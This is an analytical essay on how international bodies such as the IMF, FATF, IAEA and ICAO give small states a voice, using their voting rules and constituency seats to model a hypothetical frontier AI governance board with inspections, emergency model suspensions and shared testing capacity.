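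The contrast with IDA is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a new institution, because it suggests that a seat is worth less when a rule decides who gets what. IDA divides much of its money by a formula that relies heavily on staff ratings of each country's policies. Board members used to get more from IDA too, but this advantage seems to have disappeared after 1989, as the ratings came to matter more.

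This may also help explain why the findings for the IMF and the World Bank differ. Most of the African countries in Luongo's sample are poor enough to use IDA, so one would not expect them to get the bonus that Kaja and Werker found at the IBRD. Luongo's draft suggests another reason why IMF seat-holders get better conditions but not more money: changing a loan's terms costs the great powers less than making it bigger.

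### Information, favouritism or pressure

A seat's value does not seem to come from its votes. In Luongo's results, countries with an alternate gained nearly as many conditions as countries with a director, although an alternate votes only when the director is away. Kaja and Werker also think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain their result better than voting power does.

That leaves several explanations. A director knows which reforms the staff currently favour and can help officials at home write a request that will succeed, which harms nobody. The staff may favour the director's country because they need the director's goodwill. Or the director may press the staff for special treatment. These explanations have different implications for fairness, but the lending figures don't show which of them apply.

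Luongo has some evidence that directors work harder for their own countries. At least one director took part in 10 of 19 negotiations (53%) with African members that held the seat, compared with 34 of 196 (17%) with members that did not. The records do not name the directors, so some could have come from other groups. African directors also spoke for nearly twice as long in board discussions of their home country, while directors from the five largest shareholders spoke no more than usual in those discussions.

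Edwin Mtei, a former Tanzanian finance minister who represented an African group on the Fund's board, recalled in his memoir that Tanzania's own programme preoccupied him there. Luongo quotes him as saying that he could work "without too many parochial or nationalist distractions" only after the Fund had agreed to the programme. Until then, the other countries in his group presumably got less of his time.

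This does not show that they got worse loans. Luongo compares seat-holders with other members of the same two groups, so the gap could come from either side. If the seat gave its holder two extra conditions and took two away from everyone else, the study would find the same difference of four. Africa's third seat might eventually help answer this, because it made the groups smaller. If other members lose out because the director is too busy with one country, they should now do better.

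### What Switzerland pays for its seat

A seat's value can also be estimated from what a government will give up to get it. Using a statistical test, Vreeland (2011) found in *Foreign Aid and Global Governance* that Switzerland gives more aid to the poorer countries that elect it to the boards of the IMF and the World Bank. AidData's *Politics of Aid Allocation Redux* (2011) reports that he estimated the price of the two seats at around $71 million in 2008.

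According to AidData, nearly the same countries also gave Switzerland a seat on the Global Environment Facility's Council. If the aid paid for all three seats, each cost about $24 million rather than $36 million. The aid might also have bought other favours, so these figures are rough.

The history supports the idea of a trade. In the early 1990s Otto Stich, then Switzerland's finance minister, offered to defend the Central Asian republics' interests at both institutions and support their move to a market economy if they formed a group with Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Success still eludes “Helvetistan” after 11 years*. By 2003 Swiss agencies were spending about 50 million francs ($41 million) a year in Central Asia, according to another Swissinfo report.

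But some of this aid may result from representing the countries rather than from buying their votes. Switzerland opened cooperation offices in Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because it needed to know the countries it spoke for. Once a government has an office and staff somewhere, it tends to find projects to fund.

In this case the other members gained something, at least nominally, by letting Switzerland have the seat. But a Swiss official told Swissinfo that the projects had produced no real successes in Central Asia. Poland gained more. It now takes turns holding the group's seats, and the World Bank lists it as chair of the constituency there from 2026 to 2028. According to Luongo, the Central Asian members never supply the director.

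### What might carry over to an AI body

No AI body has a board like this, so any lesson for such a body is an inference. The loan figures do not apply to an organisation that lends no money. The Swiss case is more relevant, because Switzerland joined the IMF as a creditor rather than a borrower and seems to have thought its seat worth paying for. A country with strong AI expertise might similarly offer poorer states computing time or help with cyber defence in return for their votes. Those states might reasonably prefer that to one turn as director every few decades.

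Early information is the benefit most likely to carry over to an AI body. A director would hear about a dangerous capability or a serious incident before most governments did. The director's country could use the extra time to protect its hospitals and banks, or it could pass a company's secrets to a rival at home.

**Access to models** would be an easy favour for a great power to grant. If the United States wanted a quick, quiet decision about one of its own developers, it could offer the director's country early access to a restricted model for its security agencies, much as Luongo thinks great powers trade loan terms for cooperation. The other countries in the group might never learn of the offer.

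A director's influence over **inspections and exemptions** would depend on how much the staff could decide case by case. If inspectors chose sites by lottery or by a published rule, a director would have little to bargain for, as with IDA's formula. If governments negotiated the date of each inspection, or could request permission for a university to exceed a cap on training, the director's country would probably do better than its partners.

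Favours of this kind could do more harm than favours at the IMF. Extra loan conditions mainly affect the borrower's own people, but a data centre that escapes inspection could endanger every country in the constituency. The organisation could at least make favouritism easier to detect by fixing the order of rotation in advance and publishing all of each country's inspections and exemptions. Researchers could then check whether a country was inspected less often when it held the seat.

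## How standard-setting and technical bodies represent states

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed an international AI body in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026. It would set safety standards for AI, judge whether each country's laws and regulators meet them, and ask participating governments to trade AI technology only with countries that pass. It would not lend money or send inspectors into companies. Its models are the organisations that set rules for finance, aviation and shipping.

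Leaders could found the body with a summit declaration, which Trager thinks they could do within months. The members would then agree on standards, such as a ban on models that pose serious biological risks, and write them into national law. Other countries could check whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents by reading its laws, which are public. Companies that rent out computing power would watch for violations and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. A country that did not meet the standards could lose access to Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips and the most capable models.

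The United States and China, which have over four fifths of the world's AI computing power, would get permanent places in a core group that decides by consensus, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article. Both would be subject to the rules, but consensus would let either of them block a standard, and perhaps a finding against itself. Trager thinks the organisation would be worth founding even without them, because American and Chinese companies would have to follow its rules to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf.

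Two proposals for international AI governance draw on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) suggested that a country might have to restrict its AI imports and exports to earn its own certificate. A small country that kept buying AI services from an uncertified neighbour could then lose its certificate. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure.

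### Forty members make rules for two hundred jurisdictions

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, made up of 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. South Africa is the only African member. Russia has been suspended since 2023. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to the FATF's standards.

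A candidate for membership of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) must be "strategically important", which according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, depends on its population, GDP and banking sector. Most small countries cannot meet that test however well they follow the rules. They belong instead to one of nine regional bodies, which assess their members against the FATF's standards.

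These regional bodies are associate members of the FATF. Under the FATF's principles for its regional bodies, they and their members get confidential documents at the same time as the FATF's own members. They can offer assessors for evaluations, and their delegates can speak at the Plenary, the FATF's decision-making meeting. But only full members count towards a consensus, so a regional body has no vote. It can only try to persuade the full members, whereas an IMF director for 15 African countries can cast their votes.

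Officials from countries outside the FATF normally attend its meetings as part of a regional delegation. Since October 2024, a few countries have also attended individually, as guests. The first were the Cayman Islands and Senegal, according to The Paypers, and FATF (2025) lists Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica as later ones. In June 2026, the FATF set up an advisory group for the heads of the regional bodies (FATF, 2026). Both changes give outsiders more chances to speak but no part in decisions.

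Nigeria first attended as a guest in October 2025, at the meeting where the FATF removed it from the grey list of countries under increased monitoring. Its guest status probably didn't cause the removal. According to the FATF's account of the meeting, Nigeria had completed its action plan, as had the three other countries that left the list that day. Kenya was also a guest, and it was still on the list a year later.

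### How a country gets on the list

Experts from other countries first evaluate a country's laws and how well they work. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it has not done enough, the Plenary can put it on the grey list with an action plan and deadlines. Once the country has finished the plan, a team visits to confirm this, and the Plenary removes the country from the list. Countries with the most serious problems go on the black list, and the FATF asks all governments to apply extra checks to business with them.

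The FATF can reach consensus even when a member objects. When the members considered grey-listing Pakistan in February 2018, China and the Gulf Cooperation Council dropped their objections, according to press accounts, which left Turkey as the only objector. The FATF put Pakistan on the list that June. A country facing a listing therefore needs support from several members, and a poor country outside the FATF may have none.

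After the October 2026 meeting, 18 jurisdictions were on the FATF's grey list, and Iran, Myanmar and North Korea were on its black list, according to Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*. None of the 21 is an FATF member in its own right, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is a member. Members tend to be richer and have better-staffed regulators, so this doesn't prove bias. The FATF has also grey-listed members, including Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

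The United States is a harder test. Oliver Bullough, a journalist who writes about financial crime, argued before the country's latest evaluation that it had broken a promise to make shell companies more transparent (Bullough, *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*). In its evaluation, published on 1 December 2026, the FATF called the American system "mature and highly capable" but found "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency (Jarvis 2026, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*). The United States received a low rating on company ownership and must report back under "enhanced follow-up" (Pycraft 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). It is not on the grey list, and one low rating may not justify a listing, since the FATF looks at a country's results as a whole.

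But there is evidence that big members have been laxer on this point than some of the places they criticised. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in over 180 countries to ask for shell companies, recording whether the firms demanded proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens followed the international rules more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms did especially badly. The havens had faced years of pressure from lists that the United States helped to write.

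The poorest countries have a different problem, a lack of administrative capacity. FATF President Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low rating for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A government that cannot staff its tax office will struggle to supervise estate agents for money laundering. The Tribune also reports that the FATF changed its criteria in 2024 so that it would review fewer of these countries for listing, and that it agreed that month to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries. These changes are sensible, but they came after poor countries had been subject to the lists for more than twenty years.

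### What listing achieves

Grey-listing works mainly through banks, which carry out extra checks on customers from listed countries. It is not a sanction, but Malala's *Nigeria and Kenya Have a Money Laundering Problem* describes delayed transfers and higher costs, which hurt countries like Kenya that rely on money from citizens abroad. Trager notes that a bank can face billions of dollars in fines over a risky customer, so many banks stop doing business in listed countries.

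Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimates that gray-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, based on data from 89 emerging and developing countries. The figure may be too high, since countries often get listed when investors already have other reasons to leave.

The pressure does change laws. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with FATF standards faster than other countries did. By the FATF's own count, the share of assessed countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but it found that most of them still used those laws poorly. An AI body that mostly read statutes would have the same weakness, because passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Trager's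 plan to collect reports from computing providers is meant to address this.

The financial model may not transfer fully to AI. Thousands of banks enforce the FATF's lists because they fear losing access to dollars. Only a handful of countries make the machines and chips that listed states would lose under an AI list, so one large exporter could undermine it by continuing to sell. Those exporters would also find it much easier to cut off Kenya than the United States, since many of the best chips are American designs.

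### Two more finance clubs

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, has 25 member jurisdictions: 24 countries and territories and the European Union. Each has one to three seats in the FSB's Plenary, depending on the size of its economy and financial markets. International organisations such as the IMF are also members. The Plenary decides by consensus, and its decisions are not legally binding.

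About 70 jurisdictions outside the FSB take part in its work through six regional consultative groups, each with one chair from an FSB member and one from a non-member. The non-member chair can attend the Plenary and pass on the group's views, but takes no part in decisions. This gives non-members a more regular voice than the FATF's guest places do, though one chair may have to speak for a dozen or more countries that disagree.

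Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) have agreed to undergo peer reviews, and the board publishes reports on how well they are carrying out its reforms. The reports show uneven progress, and members that fall behind face little more than embarrassment. In 2011 the FSB named two non-member jurisdictions, Libya and Venezuela, as uncooperative in its review of information sharing.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its members are central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and it decides by consensus. More than 100 countries have adopted at least some of its rules. Supervisors from non-member jurisdictions can comment on drafts and meet members in a consultative group, but the Committee has no seats for regional representatives.

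Members do not always follow the rules they write. In 2014 the Committee's reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept its seat. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all missed the January 2023 deadline for the latest package. Many developing countries have adopted standards designed for large international banks, partly to reassure foreign investors. If frontier developers' home countries wrote AI rules in the same way, countries with only a few small AI companies might end up with rules designed for large developers such as OpenAI.

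### Boards with seats for capability and region

The finance clubs exclude most states from membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) admit nearly every state, but in each a small board makes most of the regular decisions. Each state on these boards votes on its own behalf, as states in the regional seats would under the ISIA draft treaty.

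The IAEA has about 180 members and a 35-member Board of Governors. Every year the outgoing Board designates 13 members for one-year terms. It chooses the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in each region that those ten leave out. The General Conference, where all members sit, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a set number from each region. An AI body with the same system would guarantee seats for the leading AI powers without tying votes to chip counts. But the outgoing members would decide which states counted as advanced, and might be slow to replace one another.

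Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those who vote yes or no, and a few, including budget decisions, need two thirds. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Little more than a tenth of the Agency's members thus took one of the most serious decisions it can make. Russia and China voted against the finding but had no veto. The vote did not make Iran comply, and the following month, after Israeli and American air strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency.

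The result had more to do with Iran and the war than with the Board's design. Most governments cooperate, and inspectors can check their declared nuclear material without trouble. The Agency has much less influence over a government that has decided to resist, and filling the Board's seats differently would probably not help.

ICAO has 193 members and a Council of 36, which its Assembly elects every three years. The Assembly fills the seats in three categories: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states chosen so that every region is represented. Even the largest states have to win election. Russia lost its seat in 2022 and failed to regain it in 2025. It could not have lost a permanent seat like those Trager wants for the United States and China.

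Some small states treat a seat on the ICAO Council as shared. The Nordic and Baltic countries take turns as candidates and run a joint delegation to ICAO in Montreal. Finland won the seat in 2019 and Iceland in 2022. Legally, Iceland voted only for itself, but officials from the other countries helped it, and it had to consider their interests. The arrangement resembles a constituency without weighted votes, and the other countries can only trust the seat-holder to take their interests into account.

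States outside ICAO's Council have more power than those outside the FATF. They can join Council discussions that especially affect them, but they cannot vote. A new technical standard needs the votes of two thirds of the Council, or 24 states, and then goes to all 193 members. It fails if a majority of them register disapproval, which has apparently never happened. A government that cannot or will not apply a standard can notify ICAO of the difference, so other countries know what to expect of its airlines.

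ICAO audits governments rather than airlines, and governments have on average put roughly 70% of the audited requirements in place. Other states impose the penalties. After ICAO raised serious concerns about Thailand's safety oversight in 2015, the United States downgraded the country's rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Airlines cannot earn much from international flights if foreign airports turn them away, so governments have a strong reason to fix such problems.

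That is presumably part of why aviation appeals to people who write about AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* suggests ICAO as a better model than nuclear control and notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has backed a "global standards body". Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that the choice of institution matters less than the functions AI needs, and finds something useful in all of these bodies. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but two bodies with the same function can treat a small state very differently:

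| Body | Affected states with a vote | Indirect voice for the rest | Decision rule | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 40 members for about 200 jurisdictions (20%) | Nine regional bodies and a few guests | Consensus | Laws have improved much more than results |
| FSB | 25 of about 95 jurisdictions (26%) | Six regional consultative groups | Consensus | Uneven, even among members |
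| Basel Committee | 28 of more than 100 jurisdictions | Comments and a consultative group | Consensus | Wide adoption, often late or with changes |
| IAEA | 35 of about 180 members (19%) | The General Conference elects 22 of the 35 | Simple majority, or two thirds on some matters | Good in most states, weak against determined resistance |
| ICAO | 36 of 193 members (19%) | All members elect the Council and can reject its standards | Two thirds for technical standards | About 70% of audited requirements in place |

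The figures for the three finance clubs overstate how well they represent states, because two of the FATF's 40 members are regional organisations and outsiders rarely get a chance to replace a member. At the IAEA and ICAO, by contrast, a state without a vote this year can stand for election later.

### Whether a small membership is faster

Trager's best example of speed is the FATF, which adopted new rules on terrorist financing within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. ICAO's Council took about six months, until March 2002, to adopt its standard for stronger cockpit doors. The comparison favours the FATF's small membership, although new doors required more engineering work than recommending that governments pass laws.

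Other cases fit the claim less well. The Basel Committee had members from only 13 countries when it published its second set of capital rules in 2004, yet it took about five years to agree on them. The IAEA's Board knew by the end of 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work, but did not formally find it non-compliant until September 2005, because European governments wanted time to negotiate. In 2025 the Board was the same size but the leading governments were in closer agreement, and it voted 12 days after a critical report.

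A small body that decides by consensus can also be slow. The FATF took a year after the invasion of Ukraine to suspend Russia, and it has never put Russia on its black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. An AI core group that included the United States and China might agree within weeks on rules against helping terrorists make a virus. It would have much more trouble agreeing on a limit on training that hurt one of them more than the other, and excluding states such as Kenya would not make that agreement easier.

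The objection about costs is stronger. FATF members decide which countries to list, and the citizens of listed countries then wait longer for remittances and pay more to receive them. Members would have more reason to consider these effects if some of the people affected had a vote. Some of the harm is unavoidable because rules against money laundering have to apply wherever launderers go. A country with a vote might also use it to protect launderers.

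A country listed by an AI body could lose access to chips, cloud services and the best models, and so could any hospitals or companies there that relied on them. Listing a country with no large data centres would usually do little for safety. Barbados, for example, has no frontier developers, so a regulator there that failed every test of its ability to supervise them would endanger no one. An AI body could avoid much of the damage by requiring of each country only what its own data centres and companies make necessary. The FATF has been slow to take this approach with banks.

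An informal club need not limit membership to states, which is an advantage for AI that ICAO and the IAEA lack. The FATF deals with "jurisdictions", so Hong Kong can be a member and Taiwan belongs to the regional body for Asia and the Pacific as Chinese Taipei. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a body that restricted chip exports without it would achieve very little. China would probably resist giving Taiwan even this limited a place in an AI body, and could block it under Trager's consensus rule.

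The ICAO rule on disapproval would be worth demanding for countries other than the great powers. A small core group could adopt an urgent standard within days, and the remaining countries could strike it down afterwards if a majority objected. The great powers have little reason to fear this, since 97 of 193 states would have to object to overturn a standard. The rule would help less with listings, where the country that suffers is usually alone, so a small state also needs a representative with a vote and a duty to use it on that state's behalf.

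## A worked constituency board for frontier AI

An invented board shows how the rules on votes, majorities and directors would work together, and where they would get in each other's way. Everything in this list is an assumption:

- The body has 60 members and 1,000 votes.
- State A has 30% of whatever measure sets the weighted votes, and State B has 20%. Each has its own director.
- Twenty small states share one director. Together they have 2% of the measure, or 0.1% each.
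- The other 38 members have the remaining 48% and share nine directors.
- Adopting a testing standard takes 70% of all votes, ordering an inspection takes 75%, and restricting a model takes 85%. The 70% and 85% figures are the special majorities in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944).
- Basic votes make up either 5.5% of the total, as at the IMF, or 25%.

At 5.5%, the members divide 55 votes equally and 945 by weight. State A gets 55 ÷ 60 + 0.30 × 945, or about 284 votes. The columns below add up to 999 because of rounding.

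| | Votes with 5.5% basic votes | Votes with 25% basic votes |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 284 | 229 |
| State B | 190 | 154 |
| The 20 small states together | 37 | 98 |
| The other 38 members together | 488 | 518 |

### Who can block

A and B can block any of the three decisions if they act together. The table shows what each can do alone or with the small states.

| Majority needed | Votes needed to block | With 5.5% basic votes | With 25% basic votes |
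|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | More than 300 | A with the small states (322) | A with the small states (327) |
| 75% | More than 250 | A alone | A or B, each with the small states (327 or 252) |
| 85% | More than 150 | A alone or B alone | A alone or B alone |

Basic votes matter most in the 75% row. State A loses its veto there once basic votes exceed about 17.6% of the total, so its negotiators would probably fight hard over that number. State B loses its veto over decisions that need 85% when basic votes reach just over 27%. The small states could not block anything by themselves until basic votes reached about 41.5%, and then only decisions that need 85%.

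Now suppose that 60% of the members, or 36 of the 60, must also agree. Any 25 members can then block a decision, so the 20 small states need five allies, however few votes those allies have. Without this rule, and with basic votes at 5.5%, the small states would need 263 more votes to block a decision that requires 70% of the votes. That is as many as 21 average members from the other 38 hold. Even with basic votes at 25%, they would need 15 such members.

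A unit vote would distort this count. If 11 of the group's 20 members oppose a proposal and the director casts the whole group against it, all 20 count as opponents. With five allies outside the group, 16 members could then block a decision that 44 wanted. Under the treaty, each member should be counted individually here, even if directors still cast their groups' weighted votes as a unit.

### A testing standard in 90 days

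Suppose the staff propose a standard for testing whether models help people commit fraud, and the board will vote in 90 days. The director sends each government a short summary in the first week and allows 45 days for replies. That leaves over a month to negotiate changes.

The director needs to know whether the tests cover the languages and kinds of fraud common in each country, and whether its government could apply the standard. Many governments will struggle to answer these questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40% had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. If the same rate applied to the 20 small states, fewer than eight could check the standard properly, and that is probably an overestimate.

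*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one of them, a July 2025 test of AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A standard that relied on the same automated scoring could pass a model that is unsafe in Kiswahili, and a director without a tester who speaks Kiswahili would have no reason to object.

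There is enough time, but the likely failure is that six governments reply, 14 say nothing, and the director votes for a standard that nobody in the group has tried. The director would do better to ask for a trial in two or three of the group's languages before the vote. Under the 60% rule, five other members with the same worry could insist on this.

### An inspection in 12 hours

State B suspects that a company from State A is secretly training a model in a data centre in one of the 20 small states. It asks for an inspection, and State A objects.

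With basic votes at 5.5%, A can stop the inspection alone. At 25%, A and the host country together have 234 votes, too few to block it. But B and the other 38 members have 673 and need the rest of the small states' group to reach 750, so the director's vote decides the matter.

The director can hardly consult the group's 20 governments, because one of them is under suspicion and any of the other 19 could warn it. The director also formally represents the suspected host, and if the treaty barred the host from voting on its own case, its votes would have to be subtracted from the group's total.

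The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids most of this. Under its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, an inspection that one state requests in another goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The council may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state takes part in that decision, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspection.

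If the invented board used this rule, the inspection would proceed even if the director stayed silent, so nobody would need to warn 20 governments. The small host would lose any realistic chance of stopping an abusive request. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect unrelated secrets, and lets the council consider whether a state that abuses the procedure should pay any of the inspection's cost.

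When votes are weighted, barring an interested state from voting can give another state enough weight to block a decision alone. Suppose the board keeps its original rule, basic votes are 5.5%, and one of the small states asks to inspect State A. If A cannot vote, 716 votes remain, and more than 179 can block the inspection. State B has 190, so it could protect A, perhaps expecting the same favour later. Under the reversed rule, B's 190 votes could instead prevent the inspection from being blocked.

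Speed also depends on having inspectors ready. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can start an investigation of alleged use in under 24 hours because it keeps staff and money in place, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). But governments have been very reluctant to use challenge inspections, and no state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI inspections have a further weakness because an operator can stop a training run and copy the model elsewhere within 12 hours. Inspectors might arrive to find the building idle, so they would need tamper-resistant records from the chips.

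### A restriction by tomorrow evening

On a Friday afternoon, the staff find that a newly released model can break into hospital networks. The Director-General, who heads the staff, wants the model suspended within 24 hours.

If the board must approve the suspension first, the director might spend two hours reading the evidence and agreeing a summary, then give the governments 12 hours to reply. In some capitals, that window could run from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. Suppose each government still has an 80% chance of replying in time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 reply is about 1%, and the chance that at least 11 do is over 99%. Real replies would be less independent, because a weekend or public holiday delays many ministries at once, but the director would still have a reasonable chance of hearing from a majority and would almost certainly fail to hear from all 20.

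The suspension can also fail because members don't respond. It needs 85% of all votes, so it can pass with at most 150 votes missing. If basic votes are 25% and the director abstains for lack of instructions, 98 of those 150 are gone. The rule on members leaves even less room, since only 24 members can be missing and the group has 20. If five more members didn't answer their calls, the suspension would fail even if nobody opposed it. The double majority that protects small states from a bad standard could leave their hospitals exposed because officials were asleep.

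The European Union has a procedure for failing banks with the same deadline. According to the European Parliament, the EU's bank resolution authority adopts a rescue or closure plan, which takes effect within 24 hours unless the governments object. The European Commission has 12 hours to propose an objection, which the Council, where the governments sit, can adopt by simple majority. The Council of the European Union's *Decision 2016 228* (2016) provides for a written vote because time is so short. Clocks in EU capitals differ by at most two hours, so this vote is much easier to hold than one that polls the Caribbean and the Pacific in one night.

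The invented board could copy the procedure by letting the Director-General suspend a model unless members with more than half the votes objected. With basic votes at 5.5%, A and B together have 474 votes and would need 27 more to stop the suspension. The small states' 37 would be enough, so A and B would probably lobby their director. With basic votes at 25%, A and B would need at least 118 more. The small states would have 98, which is too few on their own, so they could be less useful to A and B despite having more votes.

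The United States imposed a real emergency restriction at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June 2026, when it was already Saturday in Nairobi. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

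The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding, but Engadget reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about the models. The restriction lasted 18 days, so under the 30-day emergency powers in the draft AI treaties, an order like this could begin and end without any director voting on it.

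### Three ways to save time

**A standing mandate** is an instruction that the governments approve in advance. The 20 states might agree that their director should support any suspension of up to 14 days if the evaluators are highly confident that a model makes attacks on hospitals much easier. For anything longer, the director would have to consult them. They could vote on the mandate every six months and settle most disagreements then. Standing mandates suit inspections especially well because the director never has to reveal the target. But models change quickly, so a mandate approved in January may not cover a danger that appears in May.

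**Delegated emergency power with later ratification** lets the Director-General act at once and the board decide afterwards. Like a standing mandate, it works even when no government can be reached, and it also covers dangers that nobody foresaw when writing a mandate. But if the Director-General's first decision is wrong, most of the damage is done before the board votes, particularly to countries whose banks or clinics rely on the suspended model. Judging by the June order, thirty days is also too long to wait for that vote. A review after seven days would give a constituency's director time to consult its governments, and would force the staff to defend their evidence while the restriction still mattered.

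After the review, the suspension should continue for a fixed period unless a majority objects. If continuing it required 85% approval, A or B could end it by doing nothing.

**Split votes** save time because the director does not have to settle disagreements in the group first. Suppose 12 governments support a suspension, five oppose it and three do not reply. With basic votes at 25%, the director would cast about 59 votes for and 25 against, and leave 15 uncast. Under a unit vote, the director would cast all 98 for the suspension, including those of the five governments that objected. Splitting the vote does not solve the problem of governments that do not reply, because their uncast votes still count against any proposal that needs a share of the total.

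A mixture is probably best. The Director-General would act in the first hours, and directors would use standing mandates at the seven-day review. Directors would split their votes on the testing standard and any permanent restriction, because there is time to ask every government and each has to enforce the result at home.

### Evidence the director cannot pass on

Directors on an AI board would handle confidential papers, as IMF directors do, but a leaked technical report on an AI model might help someone attack a hospital, which a leaked loan document could not. The evidence that a safeguard fails is often the method for breaking it, so the governments that most need persuading may be unable to see that evidence.

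The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of governments that receive a report. As an illustration, if each government has an assumed 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three governments and 18% with 20. This is why the staff would want reports to go no further than the director.

If only the director sees the evidence, the director could easily mislead the group, even by accident. To prevent this, the 20 governments could choose three technical readers from different countries, who would see the full report and tell the governments only whether the director's summary was fair. The summary could describe the danger, the proposed restriction and how confident the evaluators were. It could leave out how the attack works, because a health minister can decide without knowing that.

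State A might block readers from countries friendly with State B from seeing anything about its own companies. If it can reject readers one by one, it can end up choosing them. The treaty should let it object only for stated security reasons. The staff should release the full report to cleared officials in every member country once developers have fixed the flaw.

### Testers who need State A's permission

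A country that tests AI models can be in a weak position when another country's companies build them, as the United Kingdom shows. Its AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart has $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models.

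In September 2026 the institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By October the British testers had the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

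Twenty small states would have much less to bargain with. If their director voted to inspect State A's largest developer, each of them might worry that its ministries would lose access to that developer's models. That worry could affect the vote even if State A threatened no one. The June order also covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. A similar order could lock out most of an international body's evaluators, so the treaty would have to guarantee their access even when State A suspended everyone else's.

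States can reduce this dependence a little. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that training frontier models is out of reach for states with little existing capability, but that they can start by running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on computers they control. No foreign government can switch those models off. But users can remove the safeguards, and developers may not release future frontier models this way. Running open-weight models would give the 20 states a fallback for essential services, but it would not let them test the models that worry the board most.

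### One technical office for 20 governments

Hardly any of the 20 could afford its own version of the British institute, and even rich countries are only now building theirs. In June 2026 Germany decided to create one, but by September it had not settled many basic questions about the institute's powers, according to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. The September appeal on the Finnish president's website calls for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation", but does not specify who would control the evaluators.

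To explain why control matters, Adan and colleagues separate the authority to design a test from control over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from labelling answers in Kiswahili to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published records do not show it running any models. Canada's role was similar, so poverty cannot fully explain Kenya's role. The records do not show whether either country wanted to do more.

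They also examined 12 African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent. One was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which was funded by a foundation grant and used only about 20 hours of computing time on high-end chips. Small, useful tests can therefore be cheap. Repeating them each time a company releases a new model is harder, and none of the 12 projects had a permanent team with its own computing power and funding for several years.

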